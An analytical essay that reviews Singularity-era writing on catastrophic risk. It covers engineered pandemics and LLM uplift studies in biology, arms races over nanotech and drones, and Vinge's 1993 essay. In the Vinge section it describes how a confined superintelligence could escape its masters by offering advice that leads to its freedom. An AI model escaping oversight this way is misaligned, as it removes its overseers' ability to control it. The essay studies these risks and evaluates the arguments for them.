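Kurzweil and Joy's proposal to give such details only to approved scientists was tested more fully in 2011, when Dutch and American groups made a bird flu virus more transmissible. The same advisory board asked two journals to publish the conclusions without the methods, then reversed itself in March 2012 after the scientists revised their papers. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable system for limiting the details to approved scientists. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017.

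As Hibbard noticed, the op-ed is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's usual trust in openness. Kurzweil can defend the exception as fine-grained relinquishment, because one genome is a very small part of biology. A better rule comes from his favourite example, the defence against computer viruses. Security researchers who discover a flaw commonly tell the software company first and publish after it has issued a fix. Applied to pathogens, that practice would mean withholding the most dangerous details until a vaccine or drug exists. Somebody would still have to decide which details are dangerous, and the board changed its mind on that question within four months.

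### Dark Winter and the mousepox virus

Two events of 2001 support Kurzweil's warnings in his 2005 book. One was Dark Winter, an exercise in which former American officials and other prominent figures acted as the National Security Council during a smallpox attack. In the scenario, terrorists infected about 3,000 people in three states, and each patient infected ten others. Three more rounds of infection bring the number of new cases to

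3,000 × 10^3 = 3 million,

of whom a million would die. The players ran short of vaccine and could not contain the outbreak.

The high total depends on the assumption that each patient infects ten others. If each infected three, which some epidemiologists thought closer to past outbreaks, the same calculation gives 81,000 cases. The organizers chose both the attack and the rate of spread, so the exercise provides no evidence about the probability of either. It also provides little evidence about what an individual could engineer, because it involved natural smallpox, which only two laboratories officially hold. The exercise was more useful as a test of preparation. Over the next few years, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population.

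The other event was an actual experiment, in which Australian scientists altered the mousepox virus to try to make mice infertile and so control plagues of them. Instead, the new virus killed mice that normally survive mousepox, including many that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, and the altered virus did not escape. But the scientists had not set out to defeat a vaccine, and smallpox belongs to the same family of viruses as mousepox.

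In the same book, Kurzweil says that genetic engineering had gone thirty years without a reported accident. The mousepox experiment contradicts him if "accident" includes dangerous results that nobody intended, but not if it means only a harmful escape from a laboratory. Unintended results matter most for a warning about engineered disease. Patients had also been harmed. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old American, died in a trial of gene therapy, which uses altered viruses to carry genes into the body.

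Even a record with no accidents would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in N years, statisticians can usually rule out only a yearly probability above about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty years without an accident are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 10 per cent a year.

Laboratories have had serious accidents with pathogens that nobody engineered. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos cites a laboratory-preserved influenza strain, almost identical to one from the 1950s, that caused a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s. Rees and Pinker mention the foot-and-mouth disease that leaked from a British research site in 2007. Pathogens can be dangerous whether or not anyone edited their genes, so Kurzweil's category of genetic engineering leaves out the most relevant accidents.

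### Martin Rees's forecast and his bet with Steven Pinker

Rees gave one of the few numerical forecasts in this literature. In *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the US as *Our Final Hour*, he put the odds that present civilization would survive to 2100 at no better than even. His estimate covers every cause, including nuclear war, and refers to the collapse of civilization, which some people might survive. A 50 per cent risk of collapse over a century is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.7 per cent a year.

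Rees was more specific about biology. Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes Rees's book, in which he stakes $1,000 that by 2020 a single instance of bioterror or bioerror will have killed a million people. The Long Bets website has different terms, which Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* gives as a $400 stake and a million casualties from one event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with the winnings going to charity.

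Rees used "bioerror" to mean something that has the same effect as a terrorist attack but happens inadvertently. Ostertag, in *All We Have Is Each Other*, also quotes the rules for counting casualties. Ideally, the count should cover victims who need hospital treatment and exclude indirect deaths. If health authorities disagree, their highest figure is used. A threshold defined this way is much lower than a million deaths.

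Pinker argued that pessimists get credit for seriousness whether or not they are right, and that an extreme event of a kind that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon. The low death tolls of past attacks support him. A religious cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984 but killed none, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Pinker added that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer have the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees replied that averages are misleading when one rare event can outweigh all the ordinary years, as a stock market crash can wipe out years of gains.

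Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties before the deadline. The bet excludes natural pandemics, so the result depends on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had passed from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought he could dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they agreed to wait. The bet was still open in December 2024, when the science writer Matt Ridley reported that one of them would pay at the end of the month. He expected Rees to lose, but thought that Rees should win. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. In June a World Health Organization panel said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but did not rule out a leak.

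The bet's terms specify how to count casualties but not how to resolve a dispute over what caused them. This is a serious gap, because those responsible for an accident or a secret attack have good reason to hide the evidence.

Rees could lose his bet and still be right in his broader warning. If the event he bet on had a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through the eighteen years from 2003 to 2020 without one would have been 0.97^18, or 58 per cent. Betting on it at even odds makes sense only if the event is more likely than not, which over those years requires a probability of nearly 4 per cent a year. The true probability could be well below that, so that Pinker would probably win, and still be high enough to justify an expensive defence.

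### Many people, each with a small probability

The fear of small groups has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that n people could each cause a catastrophe and that each does so with probability p in any year. If they act independently, the chance of no catastrophe in T years is

(1 − p)^(nT) ≈ e^(−npT).

If 10,000 people could each cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the expected number of catastrophes over fifty years (npT) would be 0.5, and the chance of avoiding one would be 61 per cent. With 100,000 such people and the same individual risk, that chance would fall below 1 per cent.

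Sotos modeled how long civilizations survive to explain why astronomers have found no others. In his model, a civilization has an even chance of ending within about 0.7/(E × P) years, where E is the number of people or groups able to end it and P is the yearly probability that each will do so. To estimate how large E might become, he searched a medical database for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million authors, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five papers.

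Sotos admits that far fewer people are engineering organisms, and that none of these authors is known to be able to end civilization. As an illustration, he supposes that new techniques raise E to 10,000, and sets P at one in ten million. Civilization then has an even chance of ending within about 700 years, and a 1 per cent chance of ending within ten. If E grows by 2 per cent a year, his formula for growth shortens the 700 years to about 135.

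He was generalizing an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has one chance in ten million per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people. Taken literally, however, Cooper's inputs produce about a thousand attacks in the first year, so catastrophe comes almost immediately. Extinction takes so long only because a shrinking population contains fewer attackers.

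The formula is correct, but its inputs matter enormously. The table varies the example of 10,000 people with one chance in a million each.

| Assumption | Chance of no catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 capable people | 95% |
| 10,000 capable people | 61% |
| 100,000 capable people | 0.7% |
| 10,000 at first, with total yearly risk growing 5% a year | 12% |
| 10,000 at first, with total yearly risk falling 5% a year | 83% |
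| 10,000, with p equally likely to be zero or two in a million | 68% |

Attacks with engineered pathogens are probably not independent events. One attack may inspire imitators, which would cluster catastrophes in time, or it may frighten governments into watching laboratories much more closely. Members of a group can also fail together. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed, and it turned to nerve gas.

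The probability p that a person would attack also varies from person to person. For nearly all biologists it is practically zero, and almost all the danger comes from a few people who have both the skill and the wish to kill. Doubling the number of biology graduates would then matter less than one skilled person's decision to attack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it.

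Sotos claims that replacing his single P with a range of values would make survival less likely. He is right if the range reflects differences among people, particularly if one of them is certain to attack. But uncertainty about the average makes survival more likely, as in the last line of the table, where one of the two possibilities is a world with no danger. A forecaster who does not know p should therefore not put his best guess into the formula and treat the result as his chance of survival.

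Defence makes the largest difference over long periods. With a constant p, catastrophe eventually becomes practically certain. If the total annual risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82 per cent. Kurzweil expected nanobots to end the danger in the 2020s, so he never assumed constant risk. Sotos allows that defences can lower E, but he doubts that they would keep up, because there may be a great many possible attacks and each would need its own remedy before the disease had spread.

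His objection is strong against a defence that has to be perfect but weaker against partial measures, which his model ignores because every attack in it ends civilization. A vaccine that arrives after six months cannot prevent an epidemic, but it may prevent most of the deaths. Governments are also spending more. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to an article in *Science* listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Nobody yet knows how much the laboratory or the rules will reduce the risk.

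### Have language models increased the number of capable people?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could raise n by teaching beginners what only specialists used to know. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model had by early 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This test did not measure whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

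Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the ordinary internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

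In 2005, Kurzweil and Joy wrote as if having the genome were most of what it takes to make the weapon. The low scores in both groups count against that view. Skill still mattered a good deal, even though participants could find instructions online. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But nine beginners finished without a teacher, which suggests that some people can acquire such skills outside a university.

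The trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling the tasks in a later analysis, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a considerable advantage.

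Real attackers would also have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials and combine the tasks into one project, which the participants did not have to do. But attackers could take longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The models help much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help available.

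Hands-on skill does not come from text, but this explains only part of the gap between the two studies. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 avoided several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

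In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a future trial showing a fivefold benefit would go with only a doubling of the probability of a human-caused outbreak. Simple arithmetic would give a doubling if beginners accounted for a quarter of the present risk and only that quarter rose fivefold.

AI companies now test their own models for this danger, mostly with experts. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, and it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. According to extracts in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated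 that teams would have needed 15 working days to match their results without the model, up from 8.4 days with an earlier model. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Zvi agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed it. Anthropic also revised the threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Constantin learned from the same report that the gap in the filters had lasted 11 months and that the company had downgraded its February verdict (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The company deserves some credit for disclosing this, but a safeguard can look sound in a published assessment while it is switched off for a large group of users.

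Anthropic restricts the public version of the same underlying model more tightly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and that organizations can apply for fuller access. Screening applicants works against a beginner with no credentials, but much less well against a trained scientist with a respectable employer.

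CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis. The same analysis quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who thinks today's chatbots have added relatively little to the risk and worries more about models trained directly on genomes.

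If these reports are representative, AI has so far done more to speed up the work of people who already had the relevant training than to increase the number of people who could make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded people with that training from their trial.

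## War and weapons in Singularity writing

States employ most of the people who already know how to make weapons, and they have far more money than any terrorist group. Drexler took this seriously in 1986, and devoted more of his chapter on destruction to governments than to accidents. Kurzweil also expects armies to use the new technologies, but his 2005 book discusses future armies mainly in chapter 6, on how technology will change everyday life, rather than in chapter 8, on its dangers.

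### Kurzweil's robotic army

Kurzweil begins his passage on warfare with a trend toward "more precise missions with fewer casualties" and then describes what the American armed forces were planning. Under the Future Combat System programme, a brigade of about 2,500 soldiers would have some 3,300 networked vehicles and machines, and the Army could deploy it within 96 hours. Planners on one military project envisioned a force in 2025 that "is largely robotic". Aircraft would shrink to the size of birds and then bumblebees. Robots would fight in swarms, each following simple rules as insects do, with no central hub for an enemy to destroy. Millions of sensors not much bigger than a pinhead, known as smart dust, would fall on enemy territory to identify every person and weapon there, and might eventually release nanoweapons.

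Kurzweil expects these machines to make more of their own decisions because they will be too small and numerous for people to control each one. He expects many to be fully autonomous once AI matches human intelligence. He thinks cyberwarfare will become the central concern by the late 2030s and 2040s.

Nearly all of this describes what the weapons could do. Kurzweil mentions danger only once, when he says that self-replicating nanoweapons would bring "grave dangers" and refers readers to chapter 8. He does not ask what happens if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, or if two swarms react to each other faster than their commanders can intervene. He also says that an enemy could counter nanoweapons only with nanotechnology of its own. This would lead to an arms race, since every state that feared such weapons would have to build them, but Kurzweil presents it as proof of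 how effective they would be.

His claim about casualties also needs more support. American losses fell after Vietnam partly because the United States fought much weaker opponents. Wars between great powers stopped after 1945, well before precision weapons were common, and nuclear deterrence is a more likely reason.

In the same passage Kurzweil discloses, to his credit, that he is one of five members of the Army Science Advisory Group, which advises the US Army on its research priorities. He adds that the group's briefings and recommendations are confidential, so readers cannot find out what he advised. His role may help explain why most of his material comes from military programmes and why he quotes nobody who thinks the weapons are a bad idea, though it does not prove that he slanted the passage.

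Chapter 8 only partly fills the gap. Kurzweil discusses nuclear war and Soviet biological weapons there, and warns that a government could put undetectable nanobots in a population's food or water to control people. But the attackers he imagines using the new technologies are usually terrorists, rogue states or hackers. He gives no scenario in which two powerful governments build nanoweapons because each fears the other. He proposes antiviral drugs, police surveillance and pre-emptive action against terrorists, none of which would restrain the United States or a rival of equal strength. He proposes no treaty to limit the robotic weapons described in chapter 6.

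Other futurists had already warned about this danger. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), a notice on Kurzweil's own website, relays an article by Chris Phoenix and lists "an unstable arms race" as the first risk. Kurzweil may not have read the notice, but chapter 8 cites Phoenix's work on safe factories, so he left out a danger that people he was reading had publicly described.

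### Mark Gubrud on deterrence

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had worked out the argument in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a Foresight Institute conference. The paper contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", by which Gubrud meant AI that could replace a human brain in essentially any industrial or military task.

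Gubrud argues that molecular manufacturing would undermine two kinds of stability described in Cold War strategy. An arms race is stable if neither side can gain much by suddenly building faster, and a crisis is stable if neither side can gain much by attacking first. Nuclear missiles eventually created both kinds of stability, because each superpower could destroy the other whatever its rival did.

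The trouble starts with factories that copy themselves. Suppose that two equally advanced states can each double their output in time T, and that one starts a time d after the other. The early starter's lead is then

2^(d/T).

Gubrud thinks the doubling time could be as short as fifteen minutes. A delay of one hour would leave the late starter outnumbered 16 to 1, and two and a half hours about 1,000 to 1. Growth would stop when each state ran short of materials or energy, perhaps within a day. If their resources were equal, the late starter would reach the same limit only as much later as it had started, so the lead would last a few hours. The leader would have to attack in that time or lose its advantage. The other state, knowing this, would want to start first.

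A completed build-up might be no safer. Gubrud expects rival forces to mix in the oceans and in orbit, where no borders separate them. The typical distance between neighbouring weapons in a given volume shrinks in proportion to the cube root of their number, so a thousandfold build-up brings enemies ten times closer. An attacker could order every device to fire at the same instant, while the victim's warning signals could travel no faster than light. Seas full of tiny sensors would also expose the missile submarines that nuclear powers rely on to guarantee that they can retaliate.

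Gubrud thinks an advanced state might weaken nuclear deterrence in other ways. It could dig shelters for its whole population, build interceptors in almost any number, and send insect-sized machines to sabotage an enemy's missiles. He doubts that any state would gain a large enough lead to do all this safely, but thinks fear of a rival's lead would be enough to start the race. He also admits that nuclear powers could respond by making more bombs, perhaps millions. His conclusion that deterrence "will become obsolete" is too strong, because such a buildup might preserve it.

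As with gray goo, the result depends on the copying time. If a factory needed a month to copy itself, starting an hour late would reduce a state's relative strength by only about 0.1 per cent, and spies would have weeks to notice the build-up.

Gubrud also made a weaker version of the argument, which has lasted better. He argued that information technology might lead to the same instability even if assemblers proved unworkable. People limited the arms race during the Cold War because they got tired, made mistakes and sometimes refused to fight. Once AI could run mines, factories and battles, a government could order a build-up without anyone's consent. Ordinary machines would copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers, so a lead would take months or years to develop, not hours.

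Gubrud wanted states to agree on monitoring while at peace, ban weapons in orbit and eventually replace competing armies with an international security system. He recognized that governments would probably abandon a weak agreement in a serious crisis, when they would need it.

Treder and Phoenix later repeated the warning in *Small Machines, Big Choices*. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, from IEET, a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, adds that countries able to make everything for themselves would have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud had also expected declining trade to remove a shared interest in peace. Heavy trade among European countries did not prevent war in 1914, though trade may well make war less likely.

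### Jürgen Altmann's proposed limits

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who had written about military nanotechnology with Gubrud, paid more attention to weapons that would not need assemblers. Most of these would require only small computers, light materials and better batteries. In *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2005), he wanted governments to limit the most dangerous of these weapons before anyone deployed them, because states rarely give up a weapon they already have.

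Altmann tests each possible weapon against three groups of criteria. The first covers whether the weapon would undermine existing treaties or break the rules of war. The second covers stability, including whether the weapon would encourage a surprise attack, start an arms race or spread to other countries. The third covers harm to people, the environment and society, mainly in peacetime.

Armed autonomous vehicles raise problems for the laws of war, military stability and peacetime safety. To obey the laws of war, a machine would have to tell soldiers from civilians and recognize when a wounded enemy could no longer fight. Altmann thought this would take roughly human intelligence, which he did not expect machines to have for at least a decade. Two robotic forces facing each other at close range might start a battle because of a sensor error. In peacetime, a patrolling machine might crash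 or injure someone. Very small robots would be even more destabilizing, because a state could hide them in another country before a war, and the other side could hardly tell spying machines from weapons.

Altmann therefore proposed a ban on reusable armed vehicles without crews. It would cover remotely piloted vehicles too, because a software change could secretly make them autonomous. The United States would have had to stop mounting Hellfire missiles on its Predator drones. If governments refused the ban, he wanted them at least to require a human decision before any weapon was aimed and fired. Inspectors could not verify compliance with this rule in advance, but he pointed out that the same is true of most of the laws of war.

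The usual objection to such treaties is that terrorists do not sign them. Altmann replies that terrorists are unlikely to develop these weapons themselves and would get them from the states that did, through exports or leaks. Limits on governments would therefore also protect people from terrorists. This argument is persuasive for weapons that need a large research programme, but less so for those that anyone can assemble from commercial parts.

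He thought the United States could safely hold back, since it was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. At a London meeting in May 2010, summarized in British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), he warned that other states would probably follow if the American armed robot programme succeeded. By 2017 eleven countries had armed drones.

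Altmann (2006), in *Military Nanotechnology*, expected many of the new weapons within ten to twenty years. When he checked his estimates in 2017, about a third had been roughly right. He moved the others back by five to ten years but still wanted the same limits.

Futurists and arms-control specialists were reading each other's work. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* directs readers to Mike Treder's favourable review of Altmann's book. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, in turn, begins with Joy's warning and calls for the institutions that limit weapons of mass destruction to also deal with nanotechnology.

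### Hugo de Garis and a war over godlike machines

While Gubrud and Altmann feared wars fought with advanced machines, Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, forecast a war over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than any person. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), he calls these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He expects humanity to split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who fear that artilects would exterminate people. The Terrans would have to attack before artilects existed, because afterwards they could not win. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis leans toward the Cosmists, although he expects the war to kill billions.

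He gets that number by extending the rising death tolls of major wars since the early nineteenth century to the weapons of the late twenty-first. Standard rough figures show how this works. The Napoleonic Wars killed about 4 million people and the Second World War about 60 million, a fifteenfold increase in 130 years. Continuing at the same rate for another 150 years gives

60 million × 15^(150/130) ≈ 1.4 billion.

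The estimate depends heavily on which wars are chosen. Starting from the First World War, which killed about 20 million, the same method gives about 27 billion deaths, more than three times the world's present population. Other wars do not fit the curve. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, and no war since 1945 has come close to 60 million. Nuclear arsenals make billions of deaths possible, but past death tolls are not proof that such a war will happen, or that a dispute about AI would cause it.

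De Garis also needs to explain how two schools of thought would acquire armies. If every major government wanted artilects, the Terrans would have few weapons. If one government banned artilects while another built them, the two states would have the kind of rivalry Gubrud described, and the philosophical argument might matter less than each side's fear of losing. By 2026 people had divided over whether to build superhuman AI, as de Garis expected, but no states had gone to war over it.

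### David Correia on the military ties

In a 2010 CounterPunch article, David Correia, who taught American studies at the University of New Mexico, attacked that August's Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He described the Singularity movement as an alliance of scientists, technology investors and "military funders", and asked how technologies paid for by armed forces could ever benefit everyone equally. He cited Kurzweil's work with the US Army and said that the Pentagon agency Darpa was funding dozens of projects drawn from the movement's ideas.

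Correia is right about the Army connection, although he calls it a "research collaboration" and Kurzweil's book describes an advisory post. He gives much less evidence for his broader claim, naming no Darpa grant and no amounts. Even if he had, funding technologies that Singularity writers admire is different from funding the writers, and Darpa would presumably have wanted robots without them. He also links the Singularity Institute to Stanford University, which had hosted the first summit in 2006, but the institute was an independent charity. By his own account, the speakers at that summit included Bill McKibben, who wants to stop much of this research. McKibben's inclusion is some evidence against the claim that the organizers tolerate no criticism.

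Correia says very little about war. He is concerned about inequality, corporate power and a return of eugenics. He does not mention weapons, arms races or battles, so his article cannot show that Singularity writers neglect those dangers.

Chapter 6 of Kurzweil's book supports Correia's suspicion better than anything in Correia's own article, because in it Kurzweil, an Army adviser, describes Army plans with almost no criticism. But Correia treats the movement as if it held one opinion, and its members disagreed about war. The Foresight Institute gave Gubrud a platform, de Garis predicted the deadliest war in history, and Vinge feared that a nuclear war might prevent the Singularity. The charge that Singularity writing neglects war between states fits Kurzweil's book but not the literature as a whole.

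### The forecasts and the weapons in use

Kurzweil correctly predicted that armies would depend on drones, but he was mostly wrong about which kinds. The US government cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009, and the American army of 2025 still consisted mainly of soldiers. The war in Ukraine came closer to his description, with cheap machines often built from commercial parts. The Ukrainian government planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Early that year, a senior member of Ukraine's parliament estimated that drones were causing about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. In July, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position using only flying drones and ground robots.

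| Kurzweil's forecast | Altmann's proposed limit | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors the size of a pinhead, dropped by the million | Ban on self-contained sensors below 3 to 5 cm | No ban, and no public evidence of such use |
| Aircraft the size of birds, then bumblebees | Ban on small mobile machines, with a size limit set between 20 and 50 cm | No ban; bird-sized drones are common, bumblebee-sized ones experimental |
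| Swarms of armed robots | Ban on reusable armed vehicles without crews | No ban; small swarms have fought in Ukraine |
| Self-copying nanoweapons | Treaties on chemical and biological weapons to cover machines that enter the body | Nobody has publicly demonstrated one |

The swarms are modest so far. In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used one company's swarm software more than a hundred times, usually with three to eight drones. People chose the targets, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another.

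Autonomy has also spread for a more immediate reason than the one Kurzweil gave. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's radio signals, so a drone may lose contact with its pilot just before it reaches the target. Some drones now use a camera and software to finish attacking a target the pilot has selected. Others trail a thin optical fibre, which keeps a person in control. It is much harder to establish whether a machine has ever chosen a human target by itself. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones able to attack without a link to an operator had been used in Libya in 2020, but it did not show that they had operated without that link.

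The war in Ukraine has not supported Kurzweil's expectation of fewer casualties. In June 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated that up to 250,000 Russian soldiers and between 60,000 and 100,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died. Drones did not cause all these deaths, and artillery dominated the early fighting. But an army with millions of drones can hit many people, even though each drone can be aimed precisely at one person. Both armies in this war could make drones. Gubrud had warned in 1997 against judging future weapons by the 1991 Gulf War, in which only one side had advanced weapons.

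A Ukrainian attack on 1 June 2025 also partly resembles Gubrud's fear of hidden machines attacking nuclear forces. Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks smuggled close to Russian air bases and struck bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around 10 of those destroyed. The attack needed no nanotechnology, and it left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so deterrence between the nuclear powers survived. A similar attack on many of a nuclear power's missiles, during a crisis with another nuclear power, would be far more dangerous.

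Altmann's main ban would have missed many of these weapons. He limited it to reusable vehicles to exempt cruise missiles, which many countries already had, but most of the small attack drones in Ukraine destroy themselves on impact. His separate size limit would cover some of them, depending on where governments set it. Either rule would be hard to enforce now that so many drones use parts sold for hobbies and photography.

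Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also bans blinding lasers. Negotiators have been drafting rules that would prohibit weapons unable to comply with the laws of war and restrict others. These rules are closer to Altmann's fallback than to his ban. The talks require consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

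The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. None existed by that autumn, and the negotiators' mandate was due to end with a review conference in November. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack.

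## Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom on human extinction

Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could stay in charge of a machine far more intelligent than people. In March 1993 he presented his essay on the Singularity, subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", at a symposium sponsored by NASA. The essay was a warning, and it also did more than any other text to establish the word "Singularity" in its present sense.

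### Vinge's essay of 1993

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that "wakes up", or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend mainly on hardware, and its steady improvement led Vinge to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 is still four years away.

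Vinge took the idea of an "intelligence explosion" from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set one off. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge was one of the first people to accuse a Singularity writer of neglecting danger, complaining that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". He says that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

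Vinge calls physical extinction "one possibility" and suggests that it may not be the scariest. He imagines minds equal to ours serving as parts of larger machines, some doing nothing but signal processing. He doesn't estimate probabilities, and he gives extinction one sentence and an aside about Drexler's fear that governments might no longer need citizens.

People who hope to control a superhuman machine usually propose confining it or building rules into it, and Drexler had suggested both. Vinge argues that confinement would fail. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner, so that five years for the prisoner last about two and a half minutes for the masters. Within a few years of prisoner time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

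The difference in speed is also a disadvantage for the prisoner. If a master took one minute to answer a question, the prisoner would wait nearly two years for the reply and learn little about its masters in the meantime. Vinge's point about advice is stronger, because a machine is safe but useless if nobody uses its output, and people who act on advice they cannot fully understand have already partly let the machine out.

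Vinge doubts rules on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. This argument is most plausible when the buyer gains the extra ability and other people bear the risk. Airlines do not compete by buying unsafe aircraft, but an army that expects to lose a war might accept a more dangerous machine.

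Vinge thinks that, because of competition, laws could not stop progress toward the Singularity even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that this argument was new in his 1993 essay. They also note that believing a transformation is inevitable creates pressure to get there first, so Vinge's claim could help make itself true. He offers little evidence for it, and most countries able to build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, despite the military advantage.

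Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, his term for joining people to computers, would be a clearly safer route, but by the end of the essay he is unsure. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge adds that evolution has given humans a deadly competitiveness that a machine built from scratch might lack. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) divides accounts of the Singularity into those about AI, which are often dystopian, and those about enhanced humans, which are usually utopian. Vinge was uneasy about both, whereas Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with AI, treats the merger as a safeguard.

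Vinge's essay proposes about ten research projects on intelligence amplification, from chess teams that pair people with computers to experiments on animal embryos. None deals with controlling a superhuman machine. Vinge says only that people can still influence the initial conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, and he admits that nobody may know which push is right. He discusses extinction but can be criticized for offering no remedy.

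### A future without a Singularity

Fourteen years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) considered what would happen if he had been wrong. He still called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome", which leaves open the possibility that a catastrophe is more likely.

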